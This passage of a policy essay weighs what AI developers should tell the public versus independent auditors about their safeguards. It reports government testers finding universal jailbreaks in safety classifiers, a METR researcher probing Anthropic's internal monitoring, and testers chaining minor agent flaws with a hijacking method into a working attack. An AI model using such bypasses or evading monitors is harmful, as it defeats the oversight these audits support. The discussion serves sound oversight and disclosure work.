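This argument is persuasive for errors that happen without an attacker, such as unreliable answers to medical questions. It is less persuasive for jailbreaks, because an attacker can use a weakness immediately, while a hospital can't repair one in somebody else's model. A hazard described as "fixed" may also still be exploitable through variations.

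A second answer is to publish the design and withhold the exploit details. Anthropic and OpenAI now do roughly this. The approach follows Kerckhoffs by keeping secret only what an attacker would need and the developer can change. But the developer decides what counts as an exploit detail, so it could use the label to hide a safeguard that hardly works, and outsiders couldn't check.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors get secure access to confidential information, test the developer's claims and publish their conclusions. The full report would go to the company's board and executives and sometimes to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar division for internal models, and suggest giving some commercially sensitive facts to auditors first and to the public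 after a short delay.

Outside experts have already found problems this way. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found several kinds of bypass, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. A member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

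A quick look may not be enough to tell whether a flaw is useful to attackers. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found flaws in an OpenAI agent that they first thought were useless to attackers. According to OpenAI, after further analysis they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent and produced an attack that worked about half the time.

Together, these arguments support the following division. It errs toward publication where probing would soon reveal the information anyway.

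| Detail | For the public | For auditors and governments |
|---|---|---|
| That a safeguard exists | Yes, with a notice when it changes an answer | How reliably the notice appears |
| What it blocks | Broad categories and harmless examples | Specific techniques and substances |
| Test results | Error rates, the number of attempts and who ran the test | The individual failures, and bad results before the repair |
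| Design | The main components and how they work together | The classifiers and their training data |
| Thresholds | Only the error rates they produce | The thresholds and the reasons for them |
| Monitoring rules | That monitoring takes place, and how to appeal | The patterns that trigger an investigation |
| Known bypasses | A description after the repair, once variations fail too | Full details immediately |

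One weakness of relying on auditors is that the public has to trust them. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that audits could become a checkbox exercise. They want rules against shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Every additional reader also makes a leak more likely, so auditors might have to examine the most sensitive material on the developer's premises.

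For now, a developer that wanted to mislead even a good auditor might succeed. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they describe as the best of current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

Auditors may also miss objections that users would raise immediately. The public criticism of Fable's hidden safeguard came from researchers and developers who used such models in their work. An auditor who checked only whether the safeguard worked as described could have approved it. Developers therefore have a reason to publish the rules that affect the answers users receive, even when auditors have seen everything else.

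Audits also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind it no longer hold. An auditor who approved the description of Fable's safeguards on June 9 would have had to start again on June 11, when Anthropic revised the system card.
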